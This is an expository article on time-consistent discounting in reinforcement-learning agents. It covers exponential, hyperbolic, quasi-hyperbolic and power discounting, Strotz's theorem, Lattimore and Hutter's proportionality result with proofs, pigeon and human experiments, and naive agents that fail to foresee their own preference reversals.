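# Time consistency of exponential and hyperbolic discounting in artificial agents

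## Discounting, plans and preference reversals

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model saving and borrowing, psychologists use it to describe how people and animals choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, and computer scientists use it to set how much future rewards count for a program that learns from rewards. The rule that sets these weights is called the discount function. Under most discount functions, an agent that plans carefully today will later want to abandon its plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at short delays and shallow at long ones, has this problem. Exponential discounting avoids it by cutting a reward's value by the same proportion for each further step of delay.

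In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe the setting in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning from rewards. At each step, an agent acts in its environment and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how good that step was. The agent's history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent may reach, including those that never occur.

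To choose between policies the agent needs one number for each stream of rewards. Plain addition will do if the agent has a known and finite life. For an agent with no end date it breaks down: a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every second step both add up to infinity, so the totals cannot show that the first is better. Weights solve the problem. If a reward t steps away has weight d(t), the stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth the discounted sum

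d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

With d(t) = 0.9^t, the first policy is worth 10 and the second about 5.3. If the rewards are uncertain, the agent uses their expected values in the same sum. Paul Samuelson introduced this model into economics in 1937.

The risk of death and interest rates are two other reasons to discount. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step, and does not care what happens afterwards, should weight a reward t steps away by γ^t. Interest rates lead to the same formula because someone who can borrow and lend at rate i is indifferent between 1 now and (1 + i)^t after t periods, which makes γ equal to 1/(1 + i). Lattimore and Hutter also report the objection that an explicit discount function is unnecessary because the environment's rewards can reflect both the risks of delay and any preference for early payment. They reply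 that a discount function gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

### Four discount functions

A sliding discount function weights a reward based only on its delay from the present. The agent reapplies the same function at every step, so the weight of a reward due on a fixed date changes as that date approaches. Four sliding functions are most relevant here.

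| Discount function | Weight at delay t | Parameters in the example | Weights at delays 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | γ = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25, 0.2 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t, with β below 1 | β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.365, 0.328 |
| Constant-horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | H = 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

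The exponential function (called geometric in discrete time) and the hyperbolic function have the same weights in this table up to a delay of 1, then diverge. Each step of delay halves the exponential weight. The hyperbolic weight loses half of its value on the first step, a third of what remains on the second, a quarter on the third and a fifth on the fourth. By delay 10, it is about 93 times the exponential weight. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the continuous hyperbolic discount rate at delay t as k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and falls towards zero, whereas the exponential rate is constant.

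The quasi-hyperbolic function approximates hyperbolic discounting. Its weights drop once by a factor of β after the present, and they also fall exponentially by a factor of δ with each time step. Constant-horizon discounting is cruder, but game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use a version of it.

For an agent with an unlimited lifetime, the hyperbola's weights (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) add up to infinity, so a constant stream of rewards again has infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter give two remedies. The first raises 1 + kt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes the curve very little. The second keeps the hyperbola but considers only environments in which expected rewards shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

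### Sixteen tomorrow or thirty the day after

Miller and Yampolskiy's paper on artificial general intelligence, *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), shows how hyperbolic discounting affects a plan. Their agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On day 0, it knows that on day 1 it must choose between receiving 16 units of utility immediately and 30 units on day 2.

On day 0, the reward of 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8. The reward of 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait for it. On day 1, the 16 is available immediately and worth the full 16, while the 30 is still a day away and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

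This is a preference reversal, in which the agent switches from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both draw near, without learning anything new. It happens because the ratio between neighbouring weights changes with delay. To beat the 16, the 30 has to keep more than 16/30 of its value, about 53%, over the extra day of waiting. On day 0, that extra day is the second step of the curve, and the 30 keeps two thirds of its value over it. On day 1 it is the first step, and the 30 keeps only half. Ten days before the first payment, the agent would have valued the 30 at 2.5 and the 16 at 1.45, a lead of 72%. One day before, the lead is 25%, and on the day itself the 30 is 6% behind.

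An exponential agent compares 16γ with 30γ² on day 0 and 16 with 30γ on day 1. Dividing the first pair by γ gives the second pair, so the two comparisons always have the same result. The agent prefers to wait on both days if γ exceeds 16/30, prefers not to wait on either day if γ is below 16/30, and is indifferent on both days if γ is exactly 16/30. With γ = 0.9, the values are 14.4 and 24.3 on day 0, then 16 and 27 on day 1. With γ = 0.5, they are 8 and 7.5, then 16 and 15. On day 1, this second agent assigns the same values as the hyperbolic agent, but it never planned to wait, so it is impatient without being inconsistent.

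A hyperbolic agent does not reverse its preference on every choice. With k left as a variable in the formula, the agent plans on day 0 to wait if k is below 7, and on day 1 it takes the 16 if k is above 0.875. It therefore reverses on this choice only if k is between 0.875 and 7, and otherwise keeps the same preference on both days, as an exponential agent would.

The quasi-hyperbolic agent makes the same reversal for a different reason. On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so both are multiplied by β, which cancels, and the agent plans to wait if δ exceeds 16/30. On day 1 only the reward of 30 is still multiplied by β. With the parameters in the table, the smaller and larger rewards are worth 7.2 and 12.15 on day 0, and 16 and 13.5 on day 1. The reversal comes entirely from the smaller reward becoming immediate, whereas under hyperbolic discounting the advantage of waiting shrinks gradually.

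Constant-horizon discounting can cause the opposite reversal, from a smaller, earlier reward to a larger, later one. With H = 2, the agent on day 0 gives full weight to day 1 and none to day 2, so it plans to take the 16. A day later, the window has moved to include day 2, and the agent prefers the 30. It gets the larger reward, but it has still abandoned its plan.

### Changing the plan and learning something new

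Time consistency rules out both kinds of switch. A discount function is time consistent if a plan that is optimal by today's weights stays optimal by the weights used at every later step, in every environment. A constant-horizon agent with H = 3 is not time consistent, even though it waits on both days in the example above. Both payments are inside its window each time, but it would switch in a choice with longer delays. One reversal is enough to show that a function is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent requires a proof about the weights themselves, because no number of choices without a reversal is enough. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that, among sliding functions, only the exponential is time consistent.

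A time-consistent agent can still depart from its planned action when it learns something new. Suppose an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 plans to wait for a payment of 30 on day 2 instead of taking 16 on day 1. On day 1, it learns that the later payment has only an even chance of arriving. The 30 is now worth 30 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 13.5, so the agent takes the 16. Its policy has not changed, because on day 0 it would also have chosen the 16 in the event of this news, since 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 is more than 30 × 0.81 × 0.5 = 12.15.

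This is why Lattimore and Hutter define consistency over policies. They test whether the discount weights from an earlier step and a later step lead to the same action after a given history, including any news the agent has received. The agent that learned of the even chance passes this test, but Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic agent fails it because, when nothing unexpected has happened, its day-0 weights favor waiting and its day-1 weights favor taking the 16.

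### Pigeons, people and the shape of the curve

The hyperbola became the standard description of impatience largely through experiments on animals. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of access to grain immediately and 4 seconds of access after a 4-second wait. The birds invariably took the immediate grain. An earlier choice was then added, which determined whether the pigeons would have both options after T seconds or only the larger, delayed reward. They chose to have both options when T was short, but only the larger reward when T was long. In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) found that three of ten birds consistently pecked a key whose only effect was to remove a coming temptation, and left the key alone when it removed nothing. Removing or penalising an option that a later self would choose is called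 commitment.

*Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) contains the cleanest measurement of the reversal. Six hungry pigeons chose between a green key, which brought 2 seconds of food after a delay of D seconds, and a white key, which brought 4 seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird chose, so choosing the earlier reward did not bring the next meal any sooner. Ainslie and Herrnstein varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds over 320 sessions and eleven months, waiting for each bird's preference to settle before changing D.

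With D at 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. As D grew, all six switched to the larger one somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds. No exponential curve with a single rate can produce this switch, since adding the same delay to both options multiplies both values by the same number, so it cannot change which is larger. The experiment is much better evidence for reversals than for a particular formula such as the hyperbola. When D went back down to 0.01 seconds, four birds returned to the smaller reward and two stayed with the larger one on every trial, which no fixed curve predicts. And if the value of food equals its duration in seconds, the function 1/(1 + kt) puts the switch at D = 4 − 1/k, which is below 4 seconds for any k, while the range in which the birds switched extends to 8 seconds.

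Human subjects gave similar results. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money at various delays. When people had chosen the smaller, sooner sum, adding the same delay to both sums reversed their preference. The lecture notes *Exponential discounting anomalies* give a sample pair of choices: $20 now or $50 in three months, and $20 in one week or $50 in three months and one week. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) report that 34 of their 36 subjects switched to the smaller, earlier reward as the delays to both rewards shortened. In *Discounting of delayed rewards*, Myerson and Green (1995) fitted curves to the choices of individual young adults and found that hyperbola-like functions described them better than exponentials.

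Many of these experiments vary the delays within a set of questions and do not wait for time to pass. To infer a real change of mind from them, we have to assume that the weight people give an outcome depends on its delay from the time of choosing, not on its calendar date. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a study that did wait. Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, then offered them the choice again when the week was up. People chose healthy snacks more often in advance than on the spot.

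Later work has made the human evidence harder to interpret. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, suspected that part of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Alongside ordinary questions, such as the value today of $50 in 12 months, they asked subjects to value $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time and paid immediately. The second task involves no delay and has a correct answer, about $30.64. Subjects undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, to about the same degree as in the questions about real delays. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic function to these answers gave β = 0.85, which researchers would normally interpret as a strong preference for the present. The subjects who felt sure of their choices about real delays came close to exponential discounting.

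This is a serious problem for any study that infers time preference from the shape of a fitted curve. It is less serious for designs that add the same delay to both payments, which Enke and colleagues recommend and which test for reversals directly. Results from these designs conflict. When Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to both options in a 2010 study, most people did not switch on the choices where the hyperbola predicted they would, and those who did were as likely to switch in one direction as the other.

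One possible explanation is that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which the simple formulas ignore. This also weakens the link between reversals and hyperbolic discounting, because exponential curves can cross when each reward has its own rate. With a γ of 0.52 for the 30 and 0.4 for the 16, the 30 is worth more on day 0 (8.1 against 6.4) but less on day 1 (15.6 against 16). Glautier and colleagues (2022) allowed for this in a preregistered study with 107 participants, *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*. They estimated each person's discount rates for £820 and £1,000 and used them to predict where that person's preferences would reverse. Neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic models located the reversals with much success. The hyperbolic models predicted them slightly better, while the exponential models generally fit people's choices better.

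Economists are still testing other discount functions. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares both curves with a third, the constant-sensitivity function, in which a single parameter sets how impatience changes with delay. The function is exponential at one value of that parameter. Impatience falls with delay on one side of that value, as it does under the hyperbola, and rises on the other, which no hyperbola can produce.

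## Which discount functions keep an agent's plans fixed

In the economics paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) proved that among sliding discount functions, only exponential ones are time consistent. Strotz considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over time and chooses the plan that is best by today's weights. When the person reconsiders later, every remaining date is closer, so the same discount function gives it a new weight. Strotz asked which functions would lead the person to confirm the original plan every time. According to Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, Frank Ramsey had already noticed in 1928 that non-exponential discounting can make plans inconsistent.

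Strotz's argument starts from the condition that, in any best plan, one more unit of consumption must add the same discounted utility on every date, because otherwise the person could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. If λ(t) is the weight at delay t and m(t) is the extra utility from a little more consumption on date t, the best plan on day 0 keeps λ(t)m(t) equal across all dates. The best plan on a later day τ keeps λ(t − τ)m(t) equal across the remaining dates. The same plan can meet both conditions only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at delay t as at delay t − τ. This has to hold for every τ, so the rate must be the same at all delays, which gives λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, the result Strotz called the harmony case.

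An agent whose daily utility is the logarithm of consumption does best by dividing its stock across days in proportion to their discount weights. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and a stock of 11 units, such an agent plans to consume 6, 3 and 2 units over three days. After the first day it has 5 units left, and its weights for the two remaining days are now 1 and 1/2. It therefore consumes 3.33 units on the second day and leaves only 1.67 for the third. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.5 and a stock of 7 units, the agent plans to consume 4, 2 and 1. On the second day it divides the remaining 3 units in the ratio 2 to 1, as planned.

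The result applies only to discount functions that weight a date by how far away it is. Strotz noted that a person might give weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because of how far away that day is, or because it is the person's birthday. Only the first kind of weight changes as the day approaches. Strotz put calendar effects into the utility of each date, so his discount function depended only on distance in time. The designer of an artificial agent could instead attach the weights to dates or give the agent a new discount function at every age.

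### A separate set of weights for each age

Lattimore and Hutter published a framework in 2011 that covers all of these possibilities, and revised its definitions and proofs in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013). They number the time steps from 1, and the agent's age is the number of the current step. At each age k the agent has a discount vector dₖ, which is a list of weights, one for each date. The entry dₖ(t) is the weight that the agent at age k gives to a reward due on date t. Entries for dates before k have no effect, because those rewards are in the past. At age k, a policy with expected rewards rₖ, rₖ₊₁, … is worth

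dₖ(k)rₖ + dₖ(k + 1)rₖ₊₁ + …

The columns of the agent's discount matrix are its discount vectors, one for each age. A discount matrix is sliding if every column is the first one shifted to start at the current date, so that dₖ(t) = d₁(t − k + 1).

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time consistent if, in every environment, the vectors for any two ages have the same optimal policies after every history the agent could have reached by the later age. The 2011 definition compared a single optimal policy from each age and broke ties by an arbitrary rule, so a difference in tie-breaking could be mistaken for a change of plan. The 2013 definition avoids this by comparing the whole set of optimal policies.

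Their main result, Theorem 13, is that a discount matrix is time consistent if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖd₁(t) for every date t from k onward.

All the weights can grow or shrink together as the agent ages, but the relative weight of any two future dates has to stay the same. Strotz had found the same condition for sliding functions, where it requires the shifted function to be a positive multiple of the original. Lattimore and Hutter showed that the condition also applies when the weights do not slide.

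The table below shows whether the condition holds for the first two ages of two sliding agents. One discounts hyperbolically, using 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1, and the other discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5.

| Date | Hyperbolic, age 1 | Hyperbolic, age 2 | Age 2 ÷ age 1 | Exponential, age 1 | Exponential, age 2 | Age 2 ÷ age 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
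| 4 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 2 |

The exponential agent's weights all double between age 1 and age 2, so its preferences do not change. The hyperbolic agent's weights also rise, but the weight of the nearest date rises the most.

### Proving the theorem in both directions

Proportional weights are enough for consistency. If every weight at age k is αₖ times the corresponding weight at age 1, the value of every policy from age k onward is αₖ times what it would be with the age-1 weights. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number does not change their order, so the same policies remain optimal. αₖ must be positive because a value of zero would make the agent indifferent between all policies.

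To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with only one real decision. At date k the agent chooses between a reward of r₁ on date t₁ and a reward of r₂ on a later date t₂, and every other reward is zero. An agent with weights d prefers the earlier reward if d(t₁)r₁ is greater than d(t₂)r₂, or equivalently if

r₁/r₂ > d(t₂)/d(t₁).

The right-hand side is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it moves from t₁ to t₂. If this share differs between age 1 and age k, we can choose r₁ and r₂ so that r₁/r₂ lies strictly between the two shares. The agent then prefers the earlier reward at the age with the lower share and the later reward at the age with the higher share. The best policy therefore differs between the two ages, so the matrix is not time consistent. In a consistent matrix, the share must be the same at both ages for every pair of dates from k onward, which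 means that dₖ(t)/d₁(t) equals a constant, αₖ, for all those dates.

The argument divides by the weights, so dates with zero weight need a separate step. Suppose that date t has positive weight at age 1 and zero weight at age k, and that the agent can choose between nothing and a reward of 1 on date t. At age 1, only taking the reward is optimal. At age k, both choices are optimal, so the sets of optimal policies differ. The same argument works with the ages exchanged. A consistent matrix must therefore give positive weight to the same future dates at every age.

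This is Lattimore and Hutter's 2013 proof, except that r₂ is left free here and they set it to 1. Their 2011 proof instead uses rewards between which the agent is indifferent at age 1. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at age k, so the shares are again equal.

The choice between 16 units of utility on day 1 and 30 on day 2 is an example of this environment. Day 0 corresponds to age 1, so the rewards arrive on dates 2 and 3. The hyperbolic agent switches from the later reward to the earlier one because 16/30 lies between its shares of 2/3 at age 1 and 1/2 at age 2. With 30 as the later reward, any earlier reward between 15 and 20 would cause the same switch.

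For the quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the share drops from δ to βδ = 0.45, and 16/30 again lies between these two values.

### Deriving Strotz's result from the theorem

The derivation needs only the first two ages. Take any date t, starting from 1. Since the matrix is sliding, the weight at age 2 of a reward on date t + 1 equals the weight at age 1 of a reward on date t:

d₂(t + 1) = d₁(t).

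Since the matrix is time consistent, the theorem with k = 2 gives

d₂(t + 1) = α₂d₁(t + 1).

The left-hand sides are the same, so d₁(t) = α₂d₁(t + 1), or

d₁(t + 1)/d₁(t) = 1/α₂.

The ratio of successive weights is the same number, γ, at every date. Then d₁(2) = γd₁(1), d₁(3) = γ²d₁(1), and in general d₁(t) = γ^(t−1)d₁(1), which is exponential discounting. Sliding and consistency also imply that the weights at age k are αₖ = 1/γ^(k−1) times those at age 1, so with γ = 0.5 the weight on any given date doubles each time the agent's age increases by one step.

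In the 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter wrote α₁ instead of α₂ in this derivation. α₁ relates the first vector to itself, so it equals 1 whenever any weight is positive, and using it in the formula would rule out discounting. They also inverted the ratio in the following line. The 2013 version corrects both errors, and neither affects the result.

Because Lattimore and Hutter's weights lie between 0 and 1, γ cannot exceed 1. The derivation allows γ = 1, which means no discounting, but not γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the current reward. Such an agent has no strict preferences about the future, so it never reverses one. But it is indifferent at age 1 to what happens on date 2 and no longer indifferent at age 2, so it fails the definition based on sets of optimal policies.

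### Assumptions and the trouble with the hyperbola

Lattimore and Hutter make three assumptions to guarantee that an optimal plan exists for the agent to follow. First, the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step. Without this, an agent that could name any whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n would have no best choice. Second, rewards lie between 0 and 1. This excludes unbounded rewards but still allows the running example, because dividing both 16 and 30 by 30 leaves every preference unchanged. Third, the expected discounted value of all rewards from date t onward must approach zero as t grows, however the agent behaves.

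This assumption always holds if the weights have a finite sum. No reward exceeds 1, so the rewards from date t onward are worth at most the sum of the weights from t onward, which shrinks to zero as t grows. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, all rewards from 50 steps away onward are together worth at most about 0.05. Hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, no matter how late the sum starts, so for a hyperbolic agent the assumption holds only in some environments. It holds if the agent can receive only a fixed number of rewards, or if rewards shrink in proportion to 1/t, but it fails if the agent can earn 1 at every step forever.

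A hyperbolic agent can lack an optimal policy even when every policy has a finite value. For example, an agent might be able to stop at any date t and then receive 1 at every step from t to t². Under its weights at age 1, stopping at date t is worth 1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/t², which is roughly the natural logarithm of t. Stopping at date 10 is worth about 2.4 and stopping at date 100 about 4.6. The value grows without limit as t increases, but waiting forever is worth nothing, so no policy is optimal.

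The 2011 version of the assumption allows this case. It requires the value of the distant future to vanish under each policy separately, and that value does vanish because the payments end at t² whenever the agent stops. The 2013 version excludes the case because it requires the largest such value over all policies to vanish, and an agent that has not yet stopped can always collect more by waiting longer.

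The hyperbola's infinite sum and its inconsistency are separate problems. The environment that exposes the inconsistency contains a single payment, so the distant future is worth nothing and all three assumptions hold. Raising 1 + t to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite but does not remove the inconsistency. With a power of 1.01, the 30 keeps 66% of its value over the extra day when viewed from day 0 and 50% when viewed from day 1. Because 16/30, or about 53%, lies between the two, the agent still prefers the 30 on day 0 and the 16 on day 1.

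Strotz worked in continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter work in discrete time but expect their proof to carry over to continuous time almost unchanged, because a continuous model can include environments that change only at whole-numbered times. They also show that small departures from proportionality, such as rounding errors, do an agent little harm.

### Consistent weights that are not exponential

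Theorem 13 allows many more discount functions than the exponential. An agent that uses the same list of weights at every age, so that each date keeps its original weight, has every αₖ equal to 1 and is time consistent whatever the shape of the list. Lattimore and Hutter note that all consistent matrices have this form, apart from rescaling. Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if they stay attached to fixed dates. If the agent in the running example still uses its day-0 weights on day 1, it makes the same comparison and waits for the 30. A hyperbolic agent that could rewrite its own discounting might want to fix its weights to dates.

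Lattimore and Hutter's main example is power discounting, which gives a reward on date t the weight 1/t^β, with β above 1. With β = 2, a reward ten steps away at age 10 arrives on date 20 and has (10/20)² = 0.25 times the weight of an immediate reward. At age 100, the same delay gives a ratio of (100/110)² ≈ 0.83. A reward loses half its value at a delay of about 41% of the agent's age, which is 4 steps at age 10 and 41 steps at age 100.

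The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but never changes a plan. Given a choice between 16 on date 2 and 30 on date 3, it takes the 16, because 16/4 = 4 is more than 30/9 = 3.33. If the same two rewards arrive on dates 11 and 12, they are worth 0.13 and 0.21, so the agent waits for the 30. It would have made both choices at age 1 and kept to them, because the relative weight of dates 11 and 12 is the same at every age. Someone who saw only these two choices might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its mind.

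Designers may want an agent to grow more patient so that it keeps learning. Lattimore and Hutter discuss bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. An agent with exponential discounting eventually stops exploring, because the benefits of learning more would come too late to matter to it. If it has settled on an inferior option, the total reward it misses then grows in proportion to time. Under certain conditions, an agent that looks further ahead as it ages can make this loss grow more slowly than that. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues compared exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (2017), using a simulated agent that knew how its environment worked, and reproduced several of the theoretical results.

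An agent with a fixed lifetime is also time consistent. It gives full weight to every reward before some date m and none afterwards. If m falls after day 2, the agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 30, and if m falls between the two payments, it plans to take the 16. It follows its plan in both cases. The constant-horizon agent fails the theorem's test because its cutoff moves. With H = 2, date 3 has no weight at age 1 and full weight at age 2, and multiplying 0 by a positive number cannot give 1. But the designer of a fixed-lifetime agent must know the lifetime in advance, and the agent ignores everything after its cutoff even if it is still running.

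### A varying rate is not an inconsistent one

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent because its discount rates depend on distance from the present. People often attribute the inconsistency to the rate not being constant, but he argues that a plan can be consistent with varying rates if each rate is tied to a particular year. He imagines planning in 2008 for the consumption of his eight-year-old daughter, with a discount rate of 10% a year until 2015 and 5% a year from then until 2025, because he expects her to become less impatient. This plan is consistent because in 2014 he will still apply 5% to the year from 2015 to 2016, as he intended. It would become inconsistent if, every year, he applied 10% to the next seven years and 5% to the years after those.

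Rasmusen makes the same point with the function 1/(1 + 0.1t), whose yearly rate falls from 10% in the first year to about 7% by the sixth. Those rates give a consistent plan with a hyperbolic shape when they are attached to calendar years. He calls any scheme with rates attached to calendar years "exponential", even when the rates vary, which is a broader use of the word than Strotz's or Lattimore and Hutter's. His claim otherwise agrees with Theorem 13.

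We cannot tell from a person's weights on a single day whether the person is inconsistent. Rasmusen suggests this, but makes an exception for a constant rate. The exception does not hold, because the person may use a different rate the next day. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that discount exponentially at every step but with a factor that changes from one step to the next. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 its factor is 0.95, so the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its factor is 0.75, so the rewards are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it prefers the 100.

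An agent's patience can therefore change with age consistently or inconsistently. Power discounting makes an agent more patient because the weights of later dates are closer together, and the agent has used those weights from the beginning. Gan and colleagues' agent applies a new discount factor to its whole remaining future, including dates it had already weighted differently. Its preferences at different ages conflict even if it knows in advance that the factor will change.

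### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that researchers often confuse. Preferences are stationary if, at any one time, adding the same delay to two payments does not change which one the agent prefers. They are time invariant if the agent's preference between two payments depends only on their sizes and their delays from the present, not on the current date. They are time consistent if the agent's preference between two payments on fixed dates does not change as time passes.

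Stationarity concerns preferences at a single moment, while the other two properties compare preferences at different moments. Four of the agents discussed so far show that an agent can have one of these properties without having all three.

| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same factor at every age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | No | Yes | No |
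| Weights of 1/t² on fixed dates | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential, factor changes with age | Yes | No | No |

None of the agents has exactly two of the properties, because any two imply the third, as Halevy proves. Suppose an agent is time invariant and time consistent, and on day 0 it prefers 30 on day 2 to 16 on day 1. By time invariance, on day 1 it will prefer 30 on day 3 to 16 on day 2, since the delays are the same. By time consistency, it must already have that preference on day 0. So on day 0, delaying both payments by a day doesn't change its choice, and the same argument works for any other delay, which means the agent is stationary. The other two cases follow by similar substitutions.

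Strotz's result is a version of this argument for agents that add up weighted utilities. A sliding discount function makes preferences time invariant, so a consistent agent with a sliding function must also have stationary preferences, which only exponential weights produce. Justifying exponential discounting therefore requires a reason for the weights to slide, in addition to the value of keeping one's plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. He describes preferences about drinking wine that violate stationarity even though the person never disagrees with a future self about whether to have wine on day 10.

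*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* argues that a group whose members discount at different rates can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. Suppose that two people have an equal say, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5, and that the group averages their discount weights for each day. It must choose between 22 on day 1 and 30 on day 2. On day 0 the average weights are 0.7 and 0.53, so the payments are worth 15.4 and 15.9, and the group plans to wait. If it averages again from scratch on day 1, the 30 is worth only 21, so the group abandons the plan and takes the 22. If it keeps its day-0 weights, it waits, but the two members no longer have an equal say. The more patient member's share of the weight rises from 50% on day 0 to 64% on day 1 and 95% on day 5.

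Halevy's distinctions also affect how to read experiments on human discounting. In his terms, experiments in which people answer every question on a single day test stationarity, and their results predict changes of mind only if time invariance also holds. Halevy tested all three properties by asking first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose on two dates. In week 0, the students chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in week 4 and similar amounts in week 5. In week 4, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. They also answered the same questions for payments of about $10.

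Halevy recorded how large the later payment had to be for each student to choose it over the earlier one. If this amount is the same for both questions asked in week 0, that indicates stationarity. If the amount needed to give up an immediate payment is the same in week 0 and week 4, the student is time invariant. If the amount for the choice between payments in weeks 4 and 5 is the same whether the student answers in week 0 or week 4, the student is time consistent.

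More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students also made stationary choices. Questioning the students on a single day would therefore have misjudged many of them, both consistent and inconsistent. In the main experiment, which had 117 students in the analysis, some students might have given the same answer twice as a hedge, because a coin toss decided whether their week-0 or week-4 answers would count. Halevy ran a second version with 59 students who did not know in advance that they would face the same choice again, and found similar results. He suggests that some students' preferences changed because they could not foresee how much they would need cash in later weeks, and that others treated any delayed payment as less certain than an immediate one. Neither explanation accounts for the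 whole gap between stationarity and time consistency.

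## Agents that do not foresee their own change of mind

An agent whose discount function fails the proportionality test of Theorem 13 will prefer to abandon its plans in some environments. A naive agent does not foresee this, because it plans as if its later selves will share its present discount weights.

At each step, a naive agent finds the policy that is best under its current discount weights, assuming it will follow that policy from then on. It takes that policy's first action, then plans again at the next step with new weights. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behaviour the mixed policy, because each action can come from a different optimal policy. Replanning does not harm an exponential agent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that under exponential discounting a policy is naive exactly when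 it is optimal, at least when the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

The hyperbolic agent that plans to wait for the 30 and then takes the 16 is naive. It ends up with a reward worth 8 instead of 10 by its day-0 weights. It loses only 2 because the choice comes up once. A naive agent that faces a similar choice at every step can lose much more.

### A payment that grows with waiting

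In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can leave at any step t and receives a reward of t/(t + 1) when it does. There are no other rewards. The reward for leaving is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and it keeps rising towards 1.

At step 1, a constant-horizon agent with H = 2 compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, so it stays, intending to leave at step 2. At step 2, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and stays. Leaving one step later always gives a larger reward, so the agent never leaves and gets no reward. A longer horizon does not help, since an agent with H = 100 always plans to leave 99 steps later. An agent with H = 1 takes the 1/2 immediately, which is more than any agent with a longer constant horizon gets.

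The table shows what the payments are worth at step 1 to an exponential agent and a hyperbolic one.

| Leave at step | Payment | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.608 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.547 | 0.595 |

Both agents plan to leave at the third step, and both do. When they get there, leaving is worth 0.75, and waiting one more step is worth 0.72 to the exponential agent and 0.727 to the hyperbolic one.

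They leave because each further step of waiting adds less to the payment. It grows by 33% after the first step, 12.5% after the second and 6.7% after the third. The exponential agent will give up an immediate payment only if the next one is at least 11% larger, and the hyperbolic agent only if it is at least 10% larger. The constant-horizon agent will wait for any increase, because it gives both steps the same weight.

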